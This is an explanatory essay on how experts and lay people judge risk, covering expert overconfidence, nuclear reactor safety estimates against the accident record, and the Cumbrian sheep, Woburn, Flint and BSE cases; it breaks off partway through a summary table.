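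The mechanics must have known about the missing branches, because everyone knows that cars have ignition systems. In a new technology, some branches may be missing because nobody has thought of them. The DC-10 airliner had failures in several early flights because its designers had not realised that losing pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital control systems.

Experts are overconfident about single numbers as well. In 1976, Mary Hynes and Erik Vanmarcke asked seven internationally known geotechnical engineers to predict how high an embankment could rise before the clay under it gave way. Each engineer also gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, but none of the seven ranges contained it.

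If each engineer's range had a 50% chance of being right and their errors were independent, the chance of all seven missing would have been 1 in 128. Their errors were probably not independent, since all seven judged the same embankment and may have used similar methods. Shared errors would make the result weaker evidence about each engineer, but it still shows that the leading people in a field can all be wrong at once.

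This limits the common remedy of averaging several experts' opinions. Suppose the true value is 10 and two experts guess 6 and 16. They are off by 4 and 6, but their average of 11 is off by only 1. If they guess 14 and 16 instead, the average is off by 5, no better than picking one expert at random. Rae and Alexander recommend averaging because it is never worse than a random pick and often much better, but it can't remove a mistake that all the experts share.

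Experts can be overconfident in their judgments of risk. The Teton Dam in Idaho collapsed in 1976 while its reservoir was filling for the first time. A committee of the US House of Representatives blamed the disaster on engineers who were absolutely certain that they had solved the serious problems that came up during construction. A review of the Reactor Safety Study, the US government's 1975 calculation of nuclear accident risks, also found that the study had understated the uncertainty in its estimates.

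### Experts judging their own field

Sjöberg (2006), in *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication*, also disputes the idea that experts judge risk in a different way from the public. He argues that the same beliefs and attitudes go with high or low ratings in both groups, and that the two groups' ratings are at about the same level. He makes an exception for risks that the experts themselves are responsible for managing, which they rate far lower.

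Data from the Canadian toxicologists support the claim about structure. Slovic and colleagues averaged each toxicologist's risk ratings over the 38 hazards and correlated the averages with the toxicologists' answers to 26 statements about chemicals, government and society. Toxicologists who thought that people in authority tend to abuse their power, for example, also tended to rate risks higher. The researchers did the same for the public, and the two sets of correlations were very similar (r = 0.84).

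This seems to conflict with the Oregon experts' ratings, which were unrelated to dread or the other characteristics of hazards. But the Oregon study compared ratings of different hazards, while the Canadian one compared ratings by different people. Experts as a group can rank hazards by deaths even if those who distrust authority rate every hazard somewhat higher than their colleagues do. Sjöberg seems right that attitudes influence experts too, but it doesn't follow that attitudes explain why experts think cars are more dangerous than reactors.

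The evidence on responsibility is harder to interpret. CARISMAND's *The difference in perceptions of risk between experts and non-experts* (2018) summarises a study that Sjöberg and Britt-Marie Drottz-Sjöberg published in 1994. Experts on nuclear waste and radiation rated every hazard from nuclear technology as low, but they rated radon as high as the public did. Radon occurs naturally, so these experts may have been playing down the risks of their own industry. But the Environmental Protection Agency's experts, who had no stake in the nuclear industry, also ranked radon high, so the nuclear experts might have given the same ratings simply because they knew the radiation doses.

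A better test is to ask people with similar training but different employers the same question. Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, in *Intuitive Toxicology*, surveyed 170 members of the American Society of Toxicology, and Slovic and colleagues later repeated part of the survey in Canada. One question was whether a study showing that a chemical causes cancer in animals makes it reasonably sure that it will cause cancer in humans. These are the shares who agreed:

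| Employer | United States | Canada |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Industry | 22% | 42% |
| Universities | 49% | 58% |
| Government | 53% | 56% |

Toxicologists in industry generally trusted animal tests. In Canada, between 68% and 72% of each group agreed that an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's, and the American toxicologists in industry were, if anything, more confident than the others that animal tests are valid in general. Those in industry were more sceptical than the others only when a test had found cancer, a result that is bad for the company. This pattern looks like bias, but Slovic and colleagues warn against treating the employer as the cause, because the Canadian groups were small and the toxicologists in industry also had more experience with product testing and with human subjects.

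Experts did know more than the public about basic toxicology. In Canada, 84% of toxicologists rejected the statement that a person exposed to a chemical that can cause cancer will probably get cancer some day. In a national American sample, fewer than 25% of lay people recognised that such exposure does not make cancer likely. Toxicologists know that harm depends on the dose, whereas many lay people treated any contact with a carcinogen as harmful.

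The toxicologists agreed much less when they had to interpret new evidence. Slovic and colleagues gave them a summary of four real experiments on an unnamed chemical, one each in male rats, female rats, male mice and female mice, and asked how strong the evidence of cancer was in each. A panel for the US National Toxicology Program had already graded the same experiments. Among the toxicologists, 56% agreed with the panel about female mice and 22% about male rats, and only eight people agreed with it on all four experiments.

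Some of this disagreement was linked to opinions that had nothing to do with the chemical. Toxicologists who thought nuclear power stations a high risk tended to see more evidence of cancer in the animals, and so did female toxicologists. Views on nuclear power, sex and two other answers together explained about 16% of the variation in how respondents graded the experiments. In the same survey, 43% of the toxicologists agreed that experts can accurately estimate the health risks from chemicals in the environment, and 53% disagreed.

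## Nuclear power and the difficulty of checking rare disasters

Lay people and experts in the Oregon surveys disagreed most about nuclear power. Their disagreement was about rare accidents, and the world's reactors have had only a handful of serious ones, so almost half a century of reactor operation since then does little to show who was right.

### What each side expected

League members and students gave nuclear power the lowest death toll on the list for an average year. They also estimated how many times higher each toll would be in a disastrous year. The researchers multiplied each respondent's two answers for nuclear power to get the deaths expected in a disastrous year. *Rating the Risks* reports that almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths, and more than 25% expected at least 100,000. According to Slovic and colleagues, opponents of nuclear power thought a serious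 accident was likely within their lifetime and imagined lasting damage to a vast area.

The main expert estimate was the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the three-year project. About 50 commercial reactors were then running in the United States, and none had released a significant amount of radioactivity in an accident, so his team had no deaths to count.

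They combined fault trees with event trees. An event tree starts with a failure, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether it works. A fault tree gives the probability that the system fails, based on records of pump and valve failures and operator errors. Suppose a pipe bursts once in 2,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) and the emergency cooling fails one time in 100. The chance of both is 1 in 200,000 per reactor-year.

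The team added up the probabilities of all the accident sequences that melt the fuel and estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. They expected most core melts to kill nobody. To see how bad the others could be, they calculated the results of 140,000 combinations of radioactive release, weather and nearby population.

| Deaths within about a year of the accident | Chance per reactor-year |
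| --- | --- |
| 10 or more | 1 in 3 million |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100 million |
| 3,300 (the worst case) | about 1 in 1 billion |

For 100 reactors, the worst case would have a chance of about 1 in 10 million a year, though *Rating the Risks* gives odds of 2 million to 1 against it. The team put the chance of 1,000 or more deaths at one in a million a year for 100 reactors, and compared this with the chance that a meteor would kill as many people in an American population centre.

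However, the 3,300 deaths include only those soon after the accident. CCNR's *All About Meltdowns*, from a Canadian group critical of nuclear power, notes that the study's worst case also included 45,000 fatal cancers over 50 years. Someone who guessed 40,000 deaths was therefore close to the experts' total, although most of those deaths would have come long after the disastrous year. The quarter of respondents who expected 100,000 or more guessed at least twice that total.

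Expert estimates of the worst case have also varied widely. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes a 1957 estimate of 3,400 deaths. After polling experts, the government put the chance of such an accident at around one in a million per reactor-year and admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure. A later set of estimates, which CCNR lists by plant, includes up to 19,000 early deaths at Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania. More recent NRC calculations are far lower. Atomic Insights' *State of the art analysis of the potential consequences*, a post on a pro-nuclear blog, quotes the agency's finding that the cancer risks from selected accidents were thousands of times below its safety goal.

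### The chance that the analysis is wrong

In 1977 the NRC appointed seven scientists and engineers, chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review Rasmussen's work. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the method sound and recommended using it more. They could not tell whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low, but they were "certain that the error bands are understated", though they could not say by how much.

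They had found mistakes in both directions. Rasmussen's team raised the estimate by giving operators no credit for improvising in an emergency, as the staff of the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had done during a fire in 1975. The team may have lowered it by dealing poorly with common-cause failures, in which one event disables several safety systems that are supposed to back each other up.

Common causes can make simultaneous failures much more likely. If two pumps each fail one time in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both fail one time in a million. If one failure in 100 has a cause that also stops the other pump, such as a flood, both fail about one time in 100,000, or ten times as often.

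The Lewis group also doubted Rasmussen's conclusion that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by human action added almost nothing to the risk. They thought it impossible in principle to prove that a fault tree is complete. They objected that the executive summary, which most politicians and members of the public read, played down the uncertainty. An NRC history supports this criticism and reports that some officials had wanted to use fault trees to prove that reactors were safe.

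None of this means that reactors were more dangerous than Rasmussen thought. Lewis said in *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that his group had no reason to think the study had overstated or understated the risk. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* went further and argued that the study's average estimates were most likely 12 times too high, though it agreed that the error bars were too narrow, by a factor of 13.

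John Holdren, a physicist and critic of nuclear power, wrote in 1976, in *Nuclear controversy and the limitations of decision-making by experts*, that policy makers should stop waiting for technical agreement where none was possible. In a passage that Slovic and colleagues quote, he argued that reactors are so complicated that the chance of a serious error in the safety analysis is "so big as to render meaningless the tiny computed probability of accident".

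This can be put as a formula. Let p be the calculated probability of an accident, e the chance that the analysis contains a serious error, and q the probability of the accident if it does. Then the probability one should believe is

P = (1 − e)p + eq

The calculated probability of Rasmussen's worst case is one in a billion. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the calculation contains a serious error, and that the true probability would then be 1 in 100,000. That possibility alone adds 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the calculated figure, so nearly all of the risk comes from the chance of a mistake. Errors that make the estimate too high don't cancel this out, because correcting them could lower the probability by at most one in a billion.

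The core-melt estimate is much less sensitive to a serious error. Even with a 10% chance of such an error and a true rate of 1 in 1,000 in that case, P is only about three times the calculated 1 in 20,000. Holdren's argument is therefore a good reason to distrust the bottom row of the table above, but a weaker reason to distrust the core-melt estimate. In a 1990 study of five plants, the NRC similarly urged caution about core-damage estimates below 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year.

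The formula doesn't give a value for q, so a critic who thinks the true probability of a catastrophe is high still needs evidence for that from physics or the accident record.

### The accident record

The world's power reactors had run for 20,551 reactor-years by January 2026, according to the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency. During that time there were three severe accidents:

- At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, a valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. The containment building held.
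- At Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in April 1986, operators carried out a test with safety systems switched off. The power surged and the reactor exploded.
- At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in March 2011, an earthquake cut the plant's outside power and the tsunami that followed flooded its backup generators. Three cores melted.

Rasmussen's team had listed small coolant leaks and human error as important contributors to risk, and Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC was not acting on this. The accident at Three Mile Island six months later involved both. Fukushima was a common-cause failure that began with an earthquake, which fits the Lewis group's doubts about the study. The experts had identified many of the right dangers in their diagrams, even where their numbers were unreliable.

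At one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the expected number by now is 20,551/20,000, or about 1.03. If accidents happen independently and at a constant rate, the chance of exactly k accidents when λ are expected follows the Poisson distribution:

P(k) = e^(−λ) λ^k / k!

With λ = 1.03, the chance of no accident is 36%, of one 37% and of two 19%, which leaves about 8.5% for three or more. A result this unlikely suggests the estimate was too low, but chance could easily explain it.

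The answer also depends on which accidents and reactors one counts. Rasmussen's team studied only American water-cooled reactors, while Chernobyl was a Soviet design with a graphite core and no comparable containment. One can count Fukushima as one accident or as three core meltdowns.

| What is counted | Expected at 1 in 20,000 | Observed | Chance of at least that many |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
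| Accidents, all reactors | 1.03 | 3 | 8.5% |
| Melted cores, all reactors | 1.03 | 5 | 0.4% |
| Accidents, without Chernobyl's reactor type | about 1.0 | 2 | 26% |
| Accidents, American reactors (about 5,000 reactor-years) | 0.25 | 1 | 22% |
| Accidents, American reactors from the study to Three Mile Island (about 200 reactor-years) | 0.01 | 1 | 1% |

The second row is weaker evidence against the estimate than it appears, because the Poisson formula assumes independent events, and a single tsunami caused three of the five melted cores. The last row is also misleading, because the period it covers begins with the study's publication and ends with an accident. Some people would add accidents that melted a small part of a core, such as those at Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966 and at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980, which would make the estimate look worse. Rasmussen's team warned against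 applying its estimate to future reactors, which it expected to be safer.

Three accidents in 20,551 reactor-years is a rate of one per 6,850, and with so few events the 95% confidence interval runs from about one per 2,300 to one per 33,000. Rasmussen's estimate is inside that interval, but the rate Science Applications thought most likely, roughly one per 240,000, is far outside it. Even without Chernobyl, the chance of two or more accidents at that rate would be about 0.3%.

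People who expected a serious accident in their lifetime were therefore right about frequency, and they disagreed with the experts less than it seemed. With 400 reactors in the world, Rasmussen's own estimate implies a core melt about every 50 years. The disagreement was about what would happen after the core melted.

### How many people nuclear power has killed

Three Mile Island killed nobody directly. At Chernobyl, two workers died on the night of the explosion and 28 more people died of acute radiation sickness within months. These tolls are far below the 3,300 prompt deaths in Rasmussen's worst case.

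Deaths from cancer are much harder to count. In 2005 a group of United Nations agencies estimated that Chernobyl would eventually kill up to 4,000 of the 600,000 most heavily exposed people, and the World Health Organization soon raised this to 9,000 by including less contaminated areas of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine. In 2006 the epidemiologist Elisabeth Cardis and colleagues estimated 16,000 deaths across Europe by 2065, with a range of 6,700 to 38,000. The radiation scientists Ian Fairlie and David Sumner estimated 30,000 to 60,000 deaths worldwide, and Greenpeace estimated around 93,000.

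Much of this range comes from how researchers treat tiny doses. If 500 million people each receive an extra 0.5 millisieverts, about ten weeks of natural background radiation, their combined dose is 250,000 person-sieverts. If each sievert adds 5 percentage points to a person's chance of dying of cancer, that dose would cause 12,500 deaths. About 100 million of these people would die of cancer anyway, so no survey could detect the extra deaths. Some scientists doubt that such small doses do any harm. If they do, including more distant countries raises the total further.

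At Fukushima, the response to the accident killed more people than the radiation. Japan's government has attributed one worker's death from cancer to radiation. Fukushima prefecture counts about 2,300 disaster-related deaths among people who survived the earthquake and tsunami. Many were old people whom the authorities hurriedly moved out of hospitals and nursing homes, or whose health declined in temporary housing. Some of these deaths resulted from the tsunami's destruction of homes, but most came from the area's long evacuation. Rasmussen's team had treated evacuation as a way to reduce deaths and did not count the deaths it might cause.

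Our World in Data compares sources of electricity by deaths per terawatt-hour, which is roughly a year's electricity for 150,000 people in the European Union. Its figures cover accidents and air pollution:

| Source | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
| --- | --- |
| Coal | 24.6 |
| Gas | 2.8 |
| Hydropower | 1.3 |
| Wind | 0.04 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 |
| Solar | 0.02 |

The differences between nuclear, wind and solar are too small to mean much. Nearly all of the hydropower figure comes from the failure of the Banqiao dam in China in 1975, the year Rasmussen's study came out. The failure killed perhaps 171,000 people, making it the worst disaster in the history of electricity generation. Without it, the hydropower figure would be 0.04.

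The coal and gas figures are modelled estimates of deaths from European plants' air pollution, so they are also uncertain, and probably too low for countries with dirtier plants. The nuclear figure includes Chernobyl and the Fukushima evacuation but uses a low estimate of Chernobyl's cancer deaths. Reactors have generated roughly 100,000 terawatt-hours, so 60,000 deaths from Chernobyl would raise the nuclear figure to about 0.6 deaths per terawatt-hour, still well below gas. Nuclear power would need to have caused about 280,000 deaths to match gas and 2.5 million to match coal.

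This doesn't rule out an accident much worse than Chernobyl. If accidents that kill 100,000 people happened on average once every 6,850 reactor-years, there would still be about a 5% chance of having seen none so far. With today's 415 reactors, that rate would mean one such accident every 16 or 17 years. It would add about 15 deaths per reactor-year, or a little over 2 per terawatt-hour, since a typical reactor generates about 6.5 terawatt-hours a year. So even a very pessimistic reading of the record puts nuclear power near gas and far below coal in deaths per terawatt-hour.

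The experts' judgments were closer to the actual number of deaths. Lay people were right that nuclear power kills few people in a normal year, and those who expected a disaster to kill more than 10,000 may also have been right, if the higher estimates for Chernobyl are correct. But neither the record nor the mainstream estimates support 100,000 or more deaths. If "risk" means deaths, the League was wrong on any of these figures to rank ordinary electric power 17 places below nuclear power.

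### Three Mile Island as a signal

Slovic pointed out in *Science* in 1987 that the Three Mile Island accident killed nobody but led to stricter regulation, stronger public opposition and greater reliance on more expensive energy. He attributed this to the accident's high signal value, meaning that people took it as a warning of further and possibly worse accidents.

It can be rational to react strongly to an accident that kills nobody. Suppose that in 1975 someone thought Rasmussen's core-melt rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year and a critic's rate of 1 in 1,000 were equally likely to be right. American reactors had run for about 400 reactor-years by the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979. The chance of exactly one core melt in that time is 2% at Rasmussen's rate and 27% at the critic's, so the accident was about 14 times as likely if the critic was right. After the accident, the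 person should be about 93% confident in the critic's rate.

Later experience can also weaken the evidence from an accident. American reactors have run for about 4,500 reactor-years since the 1979 accident without another core melt. The chance of this was about 80% at Rasmussen's rate and 1% at the critic's. If reactors had stayed the same, this record would lower the person's confidence in the critic to about 16%. But the industry and its regulators changed a great deal after the accident, partly because it alarmed people, so the lack of another core melt could mean either that the alarm was excessive or that it helped make reactors safer.

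People on both sides took the accident as support for what they already believed. Slovic and colleagues report that some saw it as proof that a catastrophic meltdown was possible, while others saw it as confirmation that the safety systems worked. Beckmann, an advocate of nuclear power, treated the accident as an experimental test and argued that nobody had been hurt because reactors have several layers of defence and their accidents develop slowly. His argument has some merit, since the evidence that core melts were more frequent than expected was also evidence that a core melt in a reactor with strong containment could be harmless to the public.

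Professionals also treat small accidents as signals. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* describes a 1982 NRC review of 19,400 reports of events at American plants from 1969 to 1979. The review found 169 events that could have been steps towards severe core damage, with Three Mile Island ranked highest and the Browns Ferry fire second. After Chernobyl, reactor operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) to share lessons. WANO (2026) says the accident taught them how an event at one plant affects the entire industry.

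### What the accidents cost

Fukushima shows how large these wider effects can be. Many reactors closed for good after the accident, and nuclear power's share of the world's electricity fell from a peak of 17.5% in 1996 to 9.0% in 2025, according to WISE International (2026), which campaigns against nuclear power. The decline began well before 2011, and cheap gas and the high cost of new reactors also contributed to it.

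Closing reactors can cause deaths if fossil fuels replace them. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that Germany's nuclear phase-out caused about 1,100 additional deaths a year, mainly from air pollution as coal plants ran more. People may therefore learn something true about reactors from an accident and still choose a deadlier alternative.

The direct costs were also much higher than Rasmussen's team expected. Its worst case, which it gave a chance of about one in a billion per reactor-year, was $14 billion of property damage outside the plant, or roughly $90 billion in today's money. In 2023 the Japanese government put the total cost of Fukushima at 23.4 trillion yen. About 15 trillion yen of this, or roughly $100 billion, was for compensation, decontamination and storing contaminated soil, and the rest was for dismantling the plant. The figures are not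 strictly comparable, because compensation covers more than property damage and three reactors melted instead of one. Still, an accident about as costly as the team's worst case happened after fewer than 15,000 reactor-years.

The study also gave 290 square miles as the largest area from which people might have to move. The evacuation zone around Fukushima covered about 440 square miles in 2013, and the zone in Ukraine around Chernobyl covers about 1,000. People who feared a disaster were therefore closer to the truth than the experts about cost and lost land, although some of them exaggerated how permanent the damage would be. By 2024 the Japanese authorities had reopened all but about 120 square miles around Fukushima.

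## Cases in which lay people were right and experts wrong

The best-known example also followed the Chernobyl accident, when sheep farmers in Cumbria, a hilly county in north-west England, knew better than government scientists. Three other cases are often cited with it. Parents in Woburn, Massachusetts, blamed the town's water for their children's leukaemia, residents of Flint, Michigan, complained about brown tap water, and many people in Britain doubted official assurances that beef was safe. In each case lay people made several claims, some of which have held up much better than others.

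### Sheep farmers after Chernobyl

Thunderstorms in early May 1986 washed radioactive caesium out of the air onto the uplands of Britain. Government scientists said the caesium would have no effect. On 13 May, however, the Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food found 1,500 becquerels of caesium per kilogram in Cumbrian lamb, 50% above the level at which it had to act. (A becquerel is one radioactive decay per second.) On 20 June the ministry banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in parts of Cumbria and North Wales for three weeks.

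The three weeks came from a simple calculation. Lambs excrete about half their caesium every 12 days (Nisbet 2026, *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*). A lamb at 1,500 becquerels would fall below the limit of 1,000 in about a week and reach about 450 in three weeks, as long as it stopped eating contaminated grass. The ministry's scientists expected new grass to be clean because they thought the soil would bind the caesium and keep it out of the roots. Lowland clay does bind it, but caesium stays mobile in the acid, peaty soil of the hills, so the grass took it up again and the sheep kept eating it.

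On 24 July the ministry made the ban indefinite. The original restrictions covered 9,800 farms, and 335 were still restricted in 2012, according to *The Removal of Post-Chernobyl Sheep Controls* (Wearne, 2012), a paper for the board of the Food Standards Agency. The agency lifted the last controls that June, 26 years after the ministry had promised that the ban would last three weeks.

Some scientists had known about the difference between soils for decades. *Prediction of Future Levels of Long-Lived Fission Products in Milk* (Bartlett and Russell, 1966) noted that caesium enters plants fairly freely from soils rich in organic matter. But the paper estimated an average for all British milk, and it expected caesium already in the soil to have little effect on that average. Some ecologists later said that the government had ignored their warnings in 1986. The ministry wrongly applied a finding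 about ordinary farmland to an unusual place.

The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed Cumbrian farmers in the late 1980s. Those he quotes in *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992) had correctly predicted how sheep would behave and what the land could support, though none had predicted that peat would keep the caesium in circulation. Officials told them to keep lambs on the cleaner valley grass until caesium levels fell. The farmers replied that the lambs would strip the valleys within days and ruin the grazing for the next year's flock. One official talked of feeding the sheep straw, which they don't eat. Farmers who took the advice and waited could lose their compensation, because they had not sold in time.

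In the most famous episode, scientists spread bentonite, a clay mineral that binds caesium, at different concentrations on plots of hillside. They fenced in sheep on each plot to compare them with sheep on untreated ground. The farmers objected that sheep used to roaming the open hills would lose condition behind fences and spoil the results. The scientists went ahead, but later quietly gave up the experiments for the reason the farmers had given.

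Many farmers also suspected that the caesium came from Sellafield, the nuclear complex on the coast below the hills. A reactor there had burned for days in 1957 and spread caesium over much the same area, and the authorities had kept many details of the fire secret. Scientists replied that the ratio of caesium-137 to caesium-134 in the Cumbrian samples matched Chernobyl's. Caesium-134 decays much faster, so the ratio was about two to one in fresh material from Chernobyl and about ten to one in older material from Sellafield. A mixture of old and new caesium has a ratio in between, though, and officials later admitted that only about half of the caesium came from Chernobyl. The rest came from other sources, including the 1957 fire and nuclear weapons tests.

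Some farmers correctly thought that Chernobyl's fallout had landed on top of older contamination, though others wrongly said that none of the contamination had come from Chernobyl. Sellafield doesn't explain why the restrictions lasted so long, because 327 of the last 335 restricted farms were in North Wales, about 100 miles away. Still, the farmers had good reason to ask for hilltop measurements from before 1986, because the ministry could produce measurements from that period only for the coast.

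The case gives no evidence that the lamb was more dangerous than the scientists thought. The Food Standards Agency calculated that people who ate 20 kilograms of lamb a year, all from one restricted farm, would receive at most 0.21 millisieverts, about as much as four weeks of natural background radiation. Wearne adds that the limit of 1,000 becquerels was never a boundary between safe and unsafe meat. The farmers were right about sheep, land and the officials' overconfidence, but that does not mean they were right about the size of the health risk.

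The evidence for these points is uneven. Other sources confirm the mistake about soil, including *Radiocaesium*, from the Macaulay Institute, a Scottish centre for soil research, and *Ecological lessons from the Chernobyl accident*. The stories about straw and fences rest mainly on Wynne's interviews. In *Woolly thinking in the field* (Times Higher Education, 1996), a hostile book review, the biologist Lewis Wolpert asked why there were no interviews with scientists. Wynne had spoken to some ecologists, but he gives no account of the bentonite trial from the people who designed it.

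### Leukaemia in Woburn

In the early 1970s doctors found leukaemia in the three-year-old son of Anne Anderson, who lived on the east side of Woburn, an industrial town near Boston. The family learned from neighbours of two more cases within a few blocks, according to the National Association of Chronic Disease Directors' *Reducing Environmental and Occupational Cancer Risks Toolkit*. Anderson began to suspect the water. The Massachusetts Department of Public Health's *A Retrospective Study of Woburn* confirms that residents had often complained about the water's quality.

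Officials tested the wells only in 1979, after somebody found drums of industrial waste near them. Two of the town's eight wells contained trichloroethylene, an industrial solvent, and the authorities closed them. Anderson and a local clergyman, Bruce Young, then gathered reports of other sick children and marked their homes on a map. John Truman, a Boston specialist in children's blood diseases, told federal disease investigators that he had seen six children from a six-block area with the same kind of leukaemia.

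In January 1981 the state published its first investigation, Parker and Rosen's *Woburn Cancer Incidence and Environmental Hazards*. It confirmed that Woburn had more childhood leukemia than expected, with 12 cases in about a decade compared with 5.3 expected. The state said it could not connect the cases with the water, since nobody had tested the wells for the contaminants before 1979.

If leukaemia occurs at random and 5.3 cases are expected, the Poisson formula gives a chance of about 0.8% of seeing 12 or more. The number of cases is weaker evidence than it seems, because among 350 towns of Woburn's size, about as many as Massachusetts has altogether, roughly three would have an excess this large by luck alone, and those are the towns where parents would start comparing notes. The parents had better evidence in that Anderson had blamed the water years before tests showed it was polluted.

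Biostatisticians at Harvard then estimated how much water from the two wells had reached each part of Woburn. In *An Analysis of Contaminated Well Water and Health Effects in Woburn*, Lagakos, Wessen and Zelen (1986) found that greater access to this water was associated with higher rates of childhood leukaemia and of deaths around the time of birth. The epidemiologist Brian MacMahon objected in a published comment that the estimates of exposure were complex but imprecise. He added that the work was really two separate studies, one of leukaemia and one of other health problems, linked only by these estimates.

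The state's follow-up study, *A case-control study of childhood leukemia in Woburn, Massachusetts* (2002), used a computer model of the water pipes to estimate exposure. It compared 19 children who had leukaemia with 37 similar children who did not. The odds of leukaemia were about eight times as high if the mother could have received the contaminated water during pregnancy. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.73 to 95, so the data were compatible with anything from no effect to a very large one. The risk did rise with the amount of exposure in pregnancy, a statistically significant trend. It did not vary with the water a child could have drunk after birth.

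Leukaemia in Woburn returned to the expected level after 1986, which could have happened whether the water or chance had caused the cluster. The courts did not decide whether the water had caused the disease, because the chemical company W. R. Grace settled with the families after a jury found it responsible for polluting the wells but before the trial reached that question. Trichloroethylene is now a recognised cause of cancer, but mainly on evidence about the kidney.

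The parents were right that the town had an unusual number of cases and that something was wrong with the water. Their belief that the water caused the cases is plausible but unproved. *Popular epidemiology and toxic waste contamination*, the sociologist Phil Brown's study of Woburn, describes how residents and professionals also disagreed about how much statistical proof to require. Scientists usually want strong protection against false alarms. But a study of only 19 cases will miss all but a very large effect, so a town that waits for statistical significance before closing a well may drink from it for decades. A family can reasonably want the well closed on weaker evidence, because it is weighing the cost of a new water supply against the chance of more sick children.

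### Lead in Flint

In April 2014 Flint, whose finances were run by a state-appointed manager, stopped buying treated water from Detroit and began treating water from the Flint River to save money. The river water was more corrosive than Detroit's, and state environmental officials did not require the city to add a chemical that protects pipes. Residents soon complained that their water was brown, smelled bad and gave them rashes. In October General Motors stopped using the water at its Flint engine plant because it was corroding metal parts.

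City and state officials kept saying that the water in Flint, Michigan, was safe. Early in 2015 a city test at the home of LeeAnne Walters found 104 parts of lead per billion. Utilities have to act if more than a tenth of the homes they sample exceed 15. Officials blamed her plumbing, although the pipes in her house were plastic. That summer the state had the city drop two samples from its survey, including hers, which brought the result below the limit. In July a state spokesman told people worried about lead that they could relax.

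Walters contacted Marc Edwards, a Virginia Tech specialist on lead in water. Residents handed out sampling kits across the city and collected 252 usable samples, about a tenth of which had more than 25 parts per billion of lead. In September the paediatrician Mona Hanna-Attisha reported that the share of young children with raised lead in their blood had roughly doubled since the switch, from 2.4% to 4.9%. The state disputed her figures for about a week and then accepted them. In October 2015 Flint went back to Detroit's water.

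The lead levels were too low for anyone to see or taste. The brown colour came mostly from iron, but it was a true sign of danger because the water was corroding both iron and lead pipes. Residents noticed the colour, but they needed a laboratory to identify the lead.

The size of the harm is less certain. Hernán Gómez and colleagues later examined blood tests of Flint children from 2006 to 2016 and found that average lead levels had risen only slightly during the water crisis and stayed well below those of 2006. Even small amounts of lead can harm children, but the effect of such a rise would be hard to detect in any one child.

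The water may also have caused an outbreak of Legionnaires' disease, a form of pneumonia, which killed at least 12 people in 2014 and 2015. Local and state health officials knew about the cases by early 2015 but did not tell the public until January 2016. According to the researcher Shobita Parthasarathy, Edwards focused so much on lead that he failed to appreciate other problems, including this one. Collins, Evans and Reyes-Galindo (2025), in *Virtual diversity revisited*, reply that he still solved one part of the problem and showed how others could have solved the rest. Both points seem fair, and the outbreak suggests that even when people have good reasons to fear one hazard, another may kill more of them.

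### Beef in Britain

In November 1986, British vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease that spread among cattle through feed containing the remains of infected cattle. A government committee concluded in 1989 that the disease was "most unlikely" to affect people, mainly because people had eaten sheep with a similar disease for centuries without apparent harm. The committee added that the consequences would be extremely serious if it was wrong. The government banned cattle brains and spinal cords from human food later that year.

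In May 1990 a cat died of a disease similar to BSE, which suggested that BSE could pass to other species through food. Beef sales fell and some schools took beef off the menu. The agriculture minister, John Gummer, responded by offering a beefburger to his four-year-old daughter on camera. Ministers and the chief medical officer said that beef was safe.

In March 1996 the British government announced that ten people had a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, which destroys the brain, and that BSE was the most likely cause. By Nisbet's count, 178 people died and the authorities slaughtered more than four million cattle. An official inquiry concluded in 2000 that the government had not lied. It found that ministers had believed the risk was remote, but had hidden their uncertainty because they were anxious to avoid panic.

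Those who doubted that beef was safe had no evidence of their own, only news about the cat. They may have disliked the idea of feeding cattle to cattle, or distrusted a ministry that had to protect both farmers and consumers. Some experts, such as the microbiologist Richard Lacey, also warned of a catastrophe. Most people went on eating beef, so it is hard to say what "the public" believed.

The doubters were right that people could catch BSE. So far it has killed about three per million people in Britain over three decades, which is closer to what ministers expected than to the worst fears. In 2000, Azra Ghani and colleagues could still not rule out 136,000 cases. The toll may still rise, because a survey of stored appendixes found signs of the infection in about 1 in 2,000 people. Nearly all the victims had one genetic type, and nobody knows whether carriers with other types will ever fall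 ill.

### When local knowledge helps

These cases suggest that lay people judge risks well when they can observe something that experts have not looked at, or when officials have a motive to reassure. But Collins and colleagues describe a case in which both conditions held and lay people were wrong, the British revolt in the late 1990s against the combined vaccine for measles, mumps and rubella (MMR). Parents had watched their children develop signs of autism soon after the injection, and health officials wanted to keep vaccination rates high. The vaccine doesn't cause autism. Countries that had introduced it saw no detectable increase in autism, and measles has since returned.

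| Case | What lay people could observe | Why officials might reassure | What held up | What failed or remains open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cumbria | How sheep graze, how much grass there is | To protect lamb sales | Waiting and fencing would not work; some caesium was older | That none came from Chernobyl |
| Woburn | Sick children nearby, bad water | Cost of replacing wells | Too many cases, polluted wells | Whether the water caused them |
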